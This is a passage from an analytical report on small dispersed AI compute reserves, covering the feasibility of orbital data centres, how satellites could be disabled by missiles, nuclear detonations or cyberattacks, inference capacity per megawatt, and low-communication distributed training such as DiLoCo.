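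If each of the 81 satellites in Google's cluster had the power of an AI1, the cluster would have about 12 megawatts, a hundredth of Colossus 2's power. The satellites would also be close together for their size, since an AI1 is 70 meters across and its neighbors would be only 100 to 200 meters away. By contrast, SpaceX's application describes satellites spread through shells up to 50 kilometers thick, according to the FCC.

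### Van Berkel's comparison of 8,000 racks and 8,000 satellites

To examine how a full-sized cluster would perform, Van Berkel compared a data center of 8,000 racks, each drawing 120 kilowatts, with 8,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. He treated one satellite as equal to one rack in computing power, so the difference between the two clusters is in the network.

In a data center on the ground, several layers of switches connect the racks, so almost any rack can send data to any other at full speed. A satellite can aim lasers at only a few neighbors, so data for a distant satellite has to pass through the satellites in between. Van Berkel tried a flat grid, in which each satellite has four links, and a cube, in which each has six. In both, links also join opposite edges, so data never has to cross more than half the grid in any direction.

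He compared the networks by their bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that can pass from one half of the machines to the other.

| | 8,000 racks | Flat grid of satellites | Cube of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | layers of switches | 89 × 90 | 20 × 20 × 20 |
| Speed of one link | 100 gigabytes/s | 12.5 gigabytes/s | 12.5 gigabytes/s |
| Bisection bandwidth | 28,800 terabytes/s | 2.25 terabytes/s | 10 terabytes/s |
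| Delay across the network | 4 microseconds | 1,800 microseconds | 600 microseconds |

A satellite link of 12.5 gigabytes (100 gigabits) a second matches the speed of Starlink's present lasers. The slower links account for a factor of eight in the gap, and the number of links accounts for the rest. Each rack has 72 links into the switches, while only 800 links in all cross the middle of the cube.

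How much this slows training depends on how much calculation the chips can do between exchanges. In van Berkel's setup, each rack or satellite holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. The machines then average the corrections that they want to make to the weights, and start again. The text they process in one round is called a batch, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token requires about six operations per weight, and each round moves about 12 bytes per weight across the middle of the network, so

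**operations per byte = 6 × tokens in the batch ÷ 12**

With a batch of one million tokens, the machines do 500,000 operations for every byte that crosses the middle of the network. Multiplying this by the bisection bandwidth gives the fastest computing speed the network allows. For the cube, that is 10 terabytes a second × 500,000, or 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The racks on the ground can reach about 2,000 × 10¹⁸, where they are limited by their chips rather than their network. Training in the cube would thus take 400 times as long as on the ground, turning a three-month run into a century, and training in the flat grid would take about 1,800 times as long.

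Van Berkel roughly estimates a hundredfold increase in training cost, using a model he calls crude. He concludes that training frontier models in space at a competitive cost is not credible within two to three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic.

### What changes with faster links and larger batches

Both of van Berkel's main assumptions are pessimistic. His links are ones that already fly, and Google's laboratory test has reached 800 gigabits a second each way. His batch is also small by recent standards. Meta used batches of up to 16 million tokens to train the largest Llama 3 model. Since the speed limit is proportional to both numbers, it is simple to see what happens when they change:

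| Link speed | Tokens per batch | Flat grid, slower than the ground by | Cube, slower than the ground by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits/s | 1 million | 1,800 times | 400 times |
| 100 gigabits/s | 16 million | 110 times | 25 times |
| 800 gigabits/s | 16 million | 14 times | 3 times |
| 10 terabits/s | 1 million | 18 times | 4 times |
| 10 terabits/s | 16 million | 1.1 times | no slower |

On this model, Google's planned links and Meta's batch size would close nearly the whole gap. Van Berkel's figure of two to three orders of magnitude therefore reflects today's satellite lasers, not a physical limit. He partly recognizes this, calling better lasers a potential game changer, but he still expects the orbital network to be worse because of its longer delays.

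The bottom row of the table is too optimistic because van Berkel's model counts only the traffic through the middle of the network. Each satellite also has to receive the averaged corrections through its own links. Six links of 100 gigabits a second carry 75 gigabytes a second in total, so the 12 terabytes in each round for a model with a trillion weights would take 160 seconds to arrive, compared with 1.2 seconds for the crossing that van Berkel counts. Larger batches would spread this delay over more work, but not nearly enough. Engineers could instead split each copy of the model among many satellites, so that each receives only part of the corrections. The satellites would then have to pass intermediate results to each other throughout the calculation, as racks on the ground do.

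Faster links would solve most of this second problem. Six links of 10 terabits a second each would give a satellite 7.5 terabytes a second, slightly more than the 7.2 that a rack has in van Berkel's data center. The prospects for training in orbit depend mainly on whether Google can get its lasers to work at that speed between moving satellites. Increasing the batch size is less promising, because beyond a certain point a larger batch uses more computing without a proportionate gain in what the model learns.

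Nobody has shown that 8,000 satellites can fly in such a formation. With neighbors 200 meters apart, the flat grid would be about 18 kilometers across, while the cluster Google has studied is two kilometers across. Satellites in a cube would have to avoid shading one another's panels. They would also need to keep up to 48,000 laser beams on target, including the long beams joining opposite edges, and route data around any satellite that fails.

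Bigger satellites would not help with the network. If each had eight times the computing power, a 10 × 10 × 10 cube of 1,000 could replace 8,000. But a cut through the middle would then cross only a quarter as many links, shared by the same total computing power. Van Berkel suggests adding satellites that carry only switches, to copy the layered network of a data center, though nobody has built one. Training methods that exchange data much less often could reduce the problem, and they would also help scattered sites on the ground.

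### How quickly SpaceX could build the constellation

Musk's million tons a year would take 5,000 Starship launches at 200 tonnes each. SpaceX similarly wrote in its IPO filing that its goal of 100 gigawatts a year "will require thousands of launches per year". Turyshev's mass figure would raise the number to between 17,000 and 29,500 launches a year. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared across three sites, and notes that Starship has reached orbit only twice.

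With 145 launches a year carrying only computing satellites, SpaceX could add 2.9 gigawatts a year if Musk's mass figure is right, or 0.5 to 0.85 gigawatts if Turyshev's is. The higher number is more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2. Reaching the FCC's 10 percent mark by 2035 would take 750 launches at Musk's figure, which is possible under the present approvals if Starship soon flies regularly. At Turyshev's figure, it would take 2,550 to 4,425 launches, but the approvals allow only about 1,300 in nine years.

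Van Berkel cites an atmospheric simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burned up on reentry each year. The aluminum oxide they left behind changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by 1.5°C and weakened the springtime ozone hole. Musk's plan would eventually bring down 100 times as much. SpaceX asked for permission to leave some dead satellites in high orbits or in orbit around the Sun, which would keep them from burning up in the atmosphere, but the FCC put off that decision.

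SpaceX is much more careful in its securities filing than Musk in public. Van Berkel quotes a passage saying that the timeline for 100 gigawatts a year "involves unproven or new innovations, and may be difficult or impossible to determine". Companies fill such filings with warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage doesn't prove that SpaceX doubts the plan. Van Berkel also points out that it concerns the plan's timing, not its feasibility. Still, it is hard to reconcile with an estimate of two to three years.

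Canales expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet. That would be a failure for a company that hopes to replace data centers on the ground, but it might be enough for a government that wanted a reserve. One hundred AI1s would supply 15 megawatts and could hold 100 separate copies of a large model. They would weigh 150 to 890 tonnes, so one to five Starships could lift them, or a few more if the folded satellites filled the rocket before reaching its weight limit. At the costs in the table above, the fleet would cost $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion.

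## How satellites that compute could be disabled

A reserve of 100 AI1 satellites, with 15 megawatts of computing, would be out of range of the drones that hit Amazon's data centers and of nearly every missile. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites in tests, and each hit its own. Any other attacker would probably have to jam the radio links, break into the control software or strike a target on the ground.

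### The argument from large numbers

The US Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, relies on having many satellites to protect its network in low Earth orbit. It is building at least 300 to 500 of them, mainly to detect and track missiles. The Defense Department plans to spend nearly $35 billion on the network through fiscal year 2029, according to the congressional auditor, GAO (2026). Derek Tournear, then the agency's director, said "Proliferation is our biggest defense" in Air University's *Proliferation Remains Best Deterrence Against Threats to U.S. Space Access*. In 2023 he argued that the satellites cost less than the missiles needed to shoot them down, according to ExecutiveGov's *SDA's Derek Tournear on Building Resilience in Space Through Satellite Proliferation*.

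That argument also applies to computing satellites, as long as each one can answer requests by itself. An AI1 would cost roughly $6 million to $15 million, including its chips and launch. The SM-3, the type of missile the US Navy used to destroy a failing American satellite in 2008, costs about $10 million to $30 million, depending on the version. Destroying seven satellites, which together provide a megawatt of computing, would therefore take $70 million to $210 million worth of missiles, even if none missed. A few cheap drones might be enough to destroy the same amount of computing on the ground.

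Tournear's evidence from the war in Ukraine is weaker. In October 2022, SpaceNews reported him saying that Russia had shot down no Starlink satellites, although it had shown a year earlier that it could hit a satellite in low orbit. But no country has ever shot down another country's satellite, even a large one that works alone, so Russia may have held back because it feared retaliation or debris, not because Starlink had too many satellites to destroy.

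### Why satellites are easy to find

A satellite can't hide the way a container or a cargo ship can. Once a radar or telescope has tracked it, an observer can calculate where it will be days later. SpaceX publishes the predicted positions of its Starlink satellites so other operators can avoid them. A satellite can change its orbit, but large changes take a lot of propellant, which makes the satellite heavier and more expensive to launch.

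The AI1 would be especially easy to see because of its large solar panels. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) notes that a current Starlink satellite, with about 105 square meters of panels, is just too faint for the naked eye. An AI1 would have 375 to 850 square meters. If its brightness grew in proportion, it would be four to eight times as bright, and people could probably see it from a dark place around dusk or dawn. Military radars and telescopes can find much smaller objects.

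### Missiles and the debris they leave

An anti-satellite missile usually destroys its target by colliding with it at several kilometers a second. In January 2007, China hit one of its old weather satellites at a height of about 865 kilometers, producing more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. In November 2021, Russia destroyed a satellite at about 480 kilometers with a missile called Nudol. The collision created more than 1,800 trackable pieces and hundreds of thousands of smaller ones, according to *Countering Russian escalation in space* (Klein and Starling Daniels, 2026). The crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter from the debris.

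The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 6,904 cataloged pieces from all such tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. Most of those probably come from the Chinese test, because the air at that height is too thin to bring debris down quickly. SpaceX wants to put most of its computing satellites above 600 kilometers, so debris from an attack there would threaten the surviving satellites for a long time.

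At 10 kilometers a second, a one-kilogram fragment carries about 50 million joules, the energy of 12 kilograms of TNT. Smaller fragments are far more common. One that punched through a solar panel would slightly reduce an AI1's power, but a hole in the radiator could drain its coolant and stop the chips. Designers could limit the loss by dividing the cooling loop into sections with valves between them, but this would add weight.

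An attacker can also launch a satellite to approach its target. In October 2026, Washington accused Moscow of deliberately moving a military satellite close to a US-registered one (Livingstone, 2026, *'The West can't stop me'*). This method might work against a few valuable satellites, but following thousands would require a similar number of pursuers.

### What Starfish Prime did to satellites

A nuclear explosion in space can damage satellites all around the planet, however many there are. On July 9, 1962, the United States set off a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometers above Johnston Island in the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. X-rays from such an explosion can damage satellites within line of sight almost instantly. Radioactive fragments of the bomb cause slower damage by giving off fast electrons. Earth's magnetic field traps many of these electrons, and they spread into a belt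 around the planet. Satellites pass through the belt repeatedly, and the radiation gradually ruins their solar cells and electronics.

Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues (2010), in *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack*, list what happened to individual satellites, including these:

| Satellite | Damage | Time after the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Ariel 1 | solar cells lost a quarter of their efficiency and the voltage dropped | voltage dropped after 4 days |
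| Transit 4B | solar panels weakened and it stopped transmitting | 24 days |
| TRAAC | solar panels weakened and it stopped transmitting | 36 days |
| Telstar 1 | one of two command decoders failed, then the whole command system | 6 weeks, then 7 months |
| OSO 1 | solar panels weakened | sent data for almost 2 more years |

Telstar, which relayed television across the Atlantic, launched the day after the explosion and flew into the new radiation belt.

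Conrad and colleagues count 24 satellites that were in orbit at the time of the test or launched in the following weeks, and found that the test definitely damaged at least eight, some of which kept working. The records therefore don't support Klein and Starling Daniels's statement that the test destroyed most of the satellites then in orbit. Other cases may have gone unrecorded, particularly on secret American and Soviet satellites.

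A much smaller bomb might be enough today. In *High Altitude Nuclear Detonations (HAND) Against Low Earth Orbit Satellites ("HALEOS")* (2001), the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency estimated that an explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons, around the size of the Hiroshima bomb, could disable all unhardened satellites in low orbit within weeks to months. In the agency's model of a 50-kiloton explosion over North Korea, X-rays would immediately hit only 5 to 10 percent of each constellation, and the radiation belt would do most of the damage.

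The agency warned that its model could overstate or understate the radiation by a factor of four, and that if it overstated it by that much, the satellites might lose little of their normal lifespan. Conrad and colleagues later put the possible error at a factor of 10 to 100.

### How long AI chips and solar panels might last

In one of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's scenarios, a 10-kiloton bomb explodes 150 kilometers above Japan. Satellites orbiting at about 800 kilometers that can tolerate 7,000 rads fail within two to four months. They would absorb roughly 60 to 120 rads a day, compared with the 150 rads a year that Google's researchers expect for their chips under normal conditions. In Google's beam test, a chip's memory first behaved irregularly after 2,000 rads. At the higher rate, a chip would absorb that dose in about two and a half to five weeks.

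Thicker shielding could make the chips last much longer. The agency assumed 2.5 millimeters of shielding in a similar scenario, while Google's researchers assume the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum, which would stop all but the most energetic electrons. Aluminum that thick around a 72-chip rack would weigh about 240 kilograms. If an AI1 met Elon Musk's target of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the shielding would make up 16 percent of its mass, so SpaceX would have a strong reason to use less.

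The solar panels are harder to protect because they must face the Sun, but thin covers help. On Explorer 14, which launched in October 1962, cells with covers less than a tenth of a millimeter thick lost 10 percent of their output after eight or nine orbits, while bare cells lost 40 to 70 percent. An AI1 that lost 20 percent of its solar power might still run some of its chips if the electronics that steer it and receive commands survived.

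The Defense Threat Reduction Agency estimated that protecting a satellite adequately against the accumulated radiation dose would add 2 to 3 percent to its cost. Kari Bingen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called hardening "really expensive" for commercial satellites in the center's *Nukes in Space* (2025). The agency's estimate is for satellites that can use radiation-tolerant electronics. Radiation-tolerant chips have usually been many years behind commercial ones, so an operator that wants the newest AI chips would have to rely mainly on shielding.

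If the radiation also disabled the steering, the satellites could no longer avoid each other. In an appendix to Klein and Starling Daniels's study, the rocket engineer John Reed describes a shell of 48 crossing orbits with 110 satellites in each. Drag would pull the disabled satellites out of their regular spacing until some collided, and the debris could then hit others in a chain reaction known as the Kessler syndrome. Reed's scenario shows how a radiation attack could lead to a debris problem that lasts much longer, though it is not a prediction.

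### The reported Russian weapon

In February 2024, the US government confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon. In April, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the government believed the weapon would carry a nuclear device. That same month, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and China abstained.

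New warnings followed in November 2026. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that such a weapon could cause the sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites, according to David (2026) in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*. Zoria (2026), in *Washington warned of a Russian nuclear satellite in 2024*, summarized German media reports that Russia could launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S within 60 days. According to those reports, Germany's foreign intelligence service and military share that assessment.

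The Kremlin dismissed the German reports. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, also doubts them. He told Cole, in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, that he sees no evidence that Russia is putting anything nuclear in orbit. Russia could also cause this kind of damage without an orbiting bomb, by exploding a warhead carried by an ordinary ballistic missile.

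*Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026) reviews articles from a journal linked to the Russian defense ministry that treat Starlink and similar networks as military targets. It argues that Russia is interested in nuclear weapons in space partly because it can't destroy such large constellations one satellite at a time. If Stein is right, adding satellites protects a constellation against missiles but gives Russia more reason to use a weapon that hits them all.

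The explosion would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites and endanger Russian cosmonauts, so Russia would probably consider it only in an extreme crisis. But Bingen points out that Russia now has less to lose in space than its rivals. The United States has no tested response to such an attack, according to a war-gaming report described in *US 'not prepared' to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says* (Livingstone, 2026). An orbital reserve could be useful in a war like the one in the Gulf, but a government preparing for a war between nuclear powers would also need a reserve on the ground.

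### Jamming, cyberattacks and ground stations

The Secure World Foundation found that 13 countries are developing ways to attack or disrupt satellites, but that only non-destructive methods are being used in current conflicts. The most common is jamming, which drowns out a radio signal with noise. According to Klein and Starling Daniels, Russian jamming and other interference often affect Starlink.

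A jammer on the ground mainly cuts off users in its area. The satellites overhead keep computing and can send their results to other places by laser. SpaceX plans to connect its computing satellites to users through Starlink, so the satellites would have many routes to the ground but would depend on Starlink's survival.

Ground stations are much easier to hit than satellites because they have fixed locations and large antennas. Some of the Russian authors Stein reviewed propose attacking control centers with precision weapons. A nuclear explosion in space could also damage stations with an electromagnetic pulse, a surge that overloads electronics. The Starfish Prime nuclear test blew out streetlights in Hawaii, more than 1,000 kilometers away. Starlink can route traffic around a lost station, but losing the few centers that control the whole fleet would be more serious.

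Shortly before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat knocked tens of thousands of satellite modems offline in Ukraine and Central Europe, according to CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space*. The attackers entered the network's management system through a badly configured remote connection and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. The attack did no physical damage to satellites or stations, and the satellite still worked, but Viasat had to ship about 30,000 replacement modems.

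An intruder in Starmind's control system might be able to stop the computers, turn the satellites' radiators toward the Sun, use up their propellant or steer them into one another. An accident can also affect every satellite at once. In July 2025, a fault in the software that runs Starlink's core network interrupted service worldwide for about two and a half hours, although thousands of its satellites were in working order.

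Tournear acknowledged this limit to the argument from numbers in 2021, when he said he worried less about missiles than about cyberattacks and tampering with suppliers' parts, because either of those could affect a whole constellation. An operator could reduce the danger by dividing the satellites into groups with separate control centers, software and passwords. A reserve spread over several companies' satellites would be safer still, but neither arrangement would protect against radiation.

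### What it costs to disable one satellite or all of them

The table compares rough costs, assuming every missile hits and the attacker already owns a nuclear warhead. The nuclear and cyberattack figures are guesses meant only to show the scale.

| Attack | Cost to the attacker | Value of the satellites affected |
|---|---|---|
| One missile against one AI1 | $10–30 million | $6–15 million |
| 100 missiles against a 15 MW reserve | $1–3 billion | $0.6–1.5 billion |
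| 6,700 missiles against a 1 GW constellation | $67–200 billion | $38–97 billion |
| One nuclear explosion | perhaps $100 million | potentially the whole constellation |
| A break-in to the shared control system | perhaps a few million dollars | potentially the whole constellation |

Having more satellites helps a great deal against missiles but hardly at all against a nuclear explosion or a break-in. No country is likely to have 6,700 suitable missiles, but a major power might be able to build 100, so a small reserve is more exposed to missiles than a large constellation. The reserve would be harder to single out if its satellites looked the same as thousands of commercial ones and the operator could move the reserve's work among them.

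### How quickly SpaceX could replace its losses

A few Starship launches could replace all 100 satellites in the reserve. Replacing a gigawatt of orbital compute would take 50 to 295 launches, or between four months and two years if SpaceX made all 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. SpaceX currently launches Starship far less often than that.

The launch sites are as visible and fixed as data centers. Two of the three Starship sites are close together on the Florida coast and account for 120 of the 145 launches a year. If an attack closed both, the Texas site could still launch 25 a year, and replacing a gigawatt would take from two to almost 12 years. Repairs can be slow even without a war. After a Falcon 9 exploded on its pad at Cape Canaveral in September 2016, SpaceX took 15 months to launch from that pad again, though the repair was less urgent because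 the company could use another pad nearby.

Spare satellites kept in orbit would avoid the wait for a launch and could do commercial work until the reserve needed them. But a nuclear explosion would expose them to the same radiation as the other satellites, so the operator would also need spares on the ground, and would have to wait for the radiation to fall before launching them. In one Defense Threat Reduction Agency scenario, replacements launched to about 800 kilometers within a year of the explosion would fail quickly. They would last almost as long as normal only if the operator waited 18 to 24 months to launch them.

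## What a small dispersed reserve could run or train

A reserve of one to 100 megawatts, whether in containers, on barges or in orbit, would have at most about a twelfth of the power of Colossus 2. It could run the largest open-weight models for thousands of people at once, but a frontier training run would take months or years. Spreading the chips over many places makes training even harder.

### Fitting a large model into one server

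The memory that a model's weights take up, in bytes, is

**number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8**

A trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each, though rounding them to four bits usually makes the model slightly less accurate. In late October 2026, the French company Mistral released a model of this size, Mistral Large 4, for anyone to download, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

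Nvidia says the GB300 chips in many current racks have 288 gigabytes of memory each, so a server with eight of them has 2.3 terabytes. Mistral's model would leave 1.8 terabytes of that free for the text it is working on. According to Nvidia, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion weights and comes close to the frontier. At four bits per weight, it would take up 1.2 terabytes, so it would also fit.

Such a server can also be fast. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that a single server with older B200 chips ran a model with 744 billion weights and sent a user up to 500 tokens a second.

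An eight-chip server draws about 15 kilowatts. An Ocean-3 wave node could power two such servers, but the computers in an Army Stryker hub get only a few kilowatts, and Google's prototype satellite has even less power.

### How many users one megawatt could serve

In a benchmark published by Nvidia, 288 GB300 chips running the model DeepSeek R1 generated 2.7 million tokens a second, or about 9,400 per chip. One megawatt can power eight racks, which hold 576 chips. At the same rate, they would generate 5.4 million tokens a second.

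The speed depends heavily on how many weights the model uses for each token. Most large models now use a design called a mixture of experts, which runs only a small part of the network for each token. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion weights per token and Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). A megawatt would therefore produce roughly four million tokens a second with Mistral's model.

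A real service would be slower than the benchmark because it has to keep some capacity free so that people don't wait. Agents, which use a model to work through long tasks, slow the chips down much more. Nvidia explains that an agent's session chains together many requests and calls to other software, while the text it has to process keeps growing. The stored calculations for that text fill the chips' memory, so fewer agents can run at once. In a test of DeepSeek on long texts, GB300s peaked at 226 tokens a second per chip, according to Wccftech's *Here's how NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra is dominating long context DeepSeek workloads*. That is about one-fortieth of the benchmark rate.

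The table applies these rates to one megawatt running Mistral Large 4. The chat row assumes a quarter of the benchmark speed.

| Work | Total tokens a second | Speed for each user | Users at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents processed in bulk | 4 million | not important | not applicable |
| Chat with quick replies | 1 million | 30 tokens a second | 33,000 |
| Agents on long tasks | 100,000 | 50 tokens a second | 2,000 |

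If each person asked ten questions a day and each answer took 2,000 tokens, including the model's hidden reasoning, the chat service could support about two million people. This estimate allows for a daytime peak at twice the average load.

Older chips would run far fewer agents on the same power. In an agent benchmark, GB300s ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s, an earlier Nvidia chip, according to TechDefused's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 runs 20x more agents per megawatt in AgentPerf*. A megawatt of H200s might therefore run as few as 100 agents. Filling a reserve with retired chips would save money but give up most of its capacity to run agents.

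Newer chips will soon make the table out of date. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt from the new Vera Rubin racks as from GB200 racks at the same reply speed. The gain is much smaller for bulk work. In Nvidia's benchmark results, a Vera Rubin rack produced 1.75 times as many tokens as a GB300 rack while using more power.

### What to run first

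Two thousand agents would not replace a country's normal use of AI, so a government would have to decide in advance who gets them. Network defenders are strong candidates, since cyberattacks are likely to accompany physical ones and agents can search code for weaknesses around the clock. Other urgent uses include assessing damage from images and reports, planning repairs to the power grid, rerouting supplies and translating intercepted messages. Work that can wait, such as summarizing archives, could run at night.

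Banking and payments, which many people in the Gulf lost in March, mostly need ordinary servers. A reserve made up entirely of AI chips would do little to restore them.

One megawatt can power 72 copies of the model on eight-chip servers. An attack that destroyed a node would stop its agents, but agents on other nodes could continue their tasks if the operator had regularly backed up the lost agents' files and working notes elsewhere. These are mostly text, so even a satellite link could carry them.

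### How long a frontier training run would take

The time needed for training is

**operations in the run ÷ (number of racks × operations per second per rack × utilization)**

Utilization is the share of the chips' top speed that they achieve in practice. A current rack can perform about half an exaFLOP, or 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, a second, and 40 percent is a typical utilization. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. Eight racks would need

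**5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4) ≈ 310 million seconds, or ten years**

Frontier runs have grown since. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that a training run at a gigawatt site would take about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times as many.

| Run | 1 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4) | 10 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
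| 3 × 10²⁷ operations | 59 years | 6 years | 7 months |

These times assume that all the chips sit together and never stop for repairs. A reserve of fixed size would also fall further behind the largest training runs each year. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the power used by those runs will grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year and reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

A small reserve could still train a useful model. Franzen reported that Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. Those chips would fill 56 racks and draw about 7 megawatts. With equally fast links between chips, a 10-megawatt reserve could repeat that run in about six weeks, and a 1-megawatt reserve could do so in about 14 months.

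Adapting an existing model takes far less computation than training one from scratch. At six operations per active weight for each token, fine-tuning Mistral's model on 10 billion tokens of new text takes 3 × 10²¹ operations. Eight racks could do that in half an hour at 40 percent utilization, or perhaps a few hours in practice. This could be valuable in a war, for example to teach a model an enemy's new code words or the details of an unfamiliar weapon.

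### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

In ordinary training, sites training a model together have to exchange their updates to its weights after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, they have to send terabytes every few seconds or less.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way for the sites to communicate much less often. They called it DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes the method as two nested loops, an inner one at each site and an outer one that joins them:

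1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone for many steps on its own share of the text.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. An "outer" optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights. It has momentum, so it also keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier updates.
6. Every site copies the updated weights and starts again.

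In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a model on eight groups of chips. It was as good as a model trained with an exchange between groups after every step, though the groups communicated 500 times less. Training also continued when some of the chips became unavailable.

Later versions reduced the traffic further. Sites can send each difference as a 4-bit number instead of a 16-bit one, or send only the largest differences and save the rest for a later round. They can also send the model in pieces while they keep training, so the chips rarely wait for the network.

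### Runs across separate sites in 2025 and 2026

Developers have now used low-communication methods to train models over ordinary internet connections, but the models were fairly small. Nvidia's two-site test used the largest model, but it exchanged corrections in the standard way instead of using a low-communication method.

| Run | Weights | Where the chips were | Links | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
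| Nvidia test, 2025 | 340 billion | two data centers 1,000 km apart | not reported | over 96% of normal speed |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | up to 20 participants with eight or more B200s each | 110 Mb/s up, 500 Mb/s down | computing 94.5% of the time |
| Google, 2026 | 12 billion | four US regions | 2–5 Gb/s | over 20 times faster than ordinary methods on such links |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 nodes, mostly home computers | home internet | 63% of a data center's |

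The efficiency figures measure different things. For Covenant-72B, 94.5 percent is the share of time the chips spent computing instead of exchanging data. It doesn't measure how much more the model might have learned from the same computation in a single data center.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then needed 70 seconds to exchange their results. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet, trained a model one-seventh as large and spent only 82 percent of its time computing. But the link speeds stated for Covenant-72B look too low for a 70-second exchange. At the reported compression, each participant would have had to upload about two gigabytes per round, which takes more than two minutes at 110 megabits a second. Downloading the other 19 contributions at 500 megabits a second would take another ten minutes.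 Perhaps the stated speeds applied to each chip instead of each participant.

Covenant-72B did about as well on standard tests as Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size after training on about half as much text, but Llama 2 dates from 2023. Training Covenant-72B took around 5 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth of what Grok 4 took. Twenty participants with eight chips each have 160 chips in total, only slightly more than two racks' worth.

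The Google result comes from *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026). Models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed links of 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198.

The Nvidia test used a much bigger model but only two sites. The 96 percent efficiency figure comes from Aigazine's *Decentralized AI training*. Epoch AI also mentions the test but doesn't give its efficiency.

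### Epoch AI's design for 23 large sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a far larger training run across the eastern United States. The plan has 23 sites next to gas power plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, for a total of 10 gigawatts. A 4,800-kilometer fiber network would connect them.

Unlike DiLoCo, this design has the sites exchange corrections after every step, so the model learns exactly as it would in one place. A step would take about five seconds and the exchange about 0.22 seconds, and training would take at most 5 percent longer. Keeping the slowdown that small for a model of 72 trillion weights would require each link between neighboring sites to carry six petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less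 than 1 percent of what the data centers would cost to build.

Separating the sites would offer some protection, because each would have a copy of the weights and the operator could lose one site and later resume with about 96 percent of the capacity. But every training step needs results from every site, so a strike on one would stop the whole run until engineers reconfigured it. The sites would also be as easy to find as today's large data centers, and they would be next to power plants that an enemy might attack anyway.

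### Which nodes have fast enough links

The link speed a node needs for low-communication training is

**bits sent per exchange ÷ time between exchanges**

Suppose a one-megawatt container helps to train a model like Mistral Large 4 and handles a million tokens per step. Each step takes about 0.18 seconds, so 500 steps take 92 seconds. To send a trillion differences at four bits each in that time, the container needs a link of about 43 gigabits a second, and it has to receive a similar amount. Ordinary training, which sends 16-bit corrections after every step, would need 2,000 times as much bandwidth.

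| Node | Link needed | Link available |
|---|---|---|
| Container, 1 MW | 43 Gb/s | enough with its own fiber, but not with Starlink |
| Wave-powered node, 400 kW | 17 Gb/s | far too slow with Starlink |
| AI1 satellite, 150 kW | 5 Gb/s | enough with a 100 Gb/s laser |

These requirements may be too low. No one has publicly reported training a trillion-weight model with 500 steps between exchanges. Google's latest tests used 24 steps, and exchanging that often would raise every figure in the table about 20-fold. A container would then need nearly a terabit a second, which a few strands of dedicated fiber can carry. A satellite would need slightly more than one current laser link can carry.

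DiLoCo therefore mostly solves the network problem for containers, barges and seabed modules that have good fiber, but they have to stay where there is fiber, and an attacker could cut it. DiLoCo helps satellites the most. Van Berkel's estimate that training in orbit would take 400 times as long assumed an exchange after every step. If satellites exchanged data only rarely, today's lasers might be fast enough, and the satellites wouldn't have to fly in a tight formation.

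Ships and wave-powered nodes that depend on Starlink still couldn't take part in this kind of training. They could help with reinforcement learning, as Panthalassa plans, because attempts at a task are mostly text. Each node also needs new weights from time to time, but it can work with a version a few updates old. The startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, according to Epoch AI.

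### Power, memory and lost nodes

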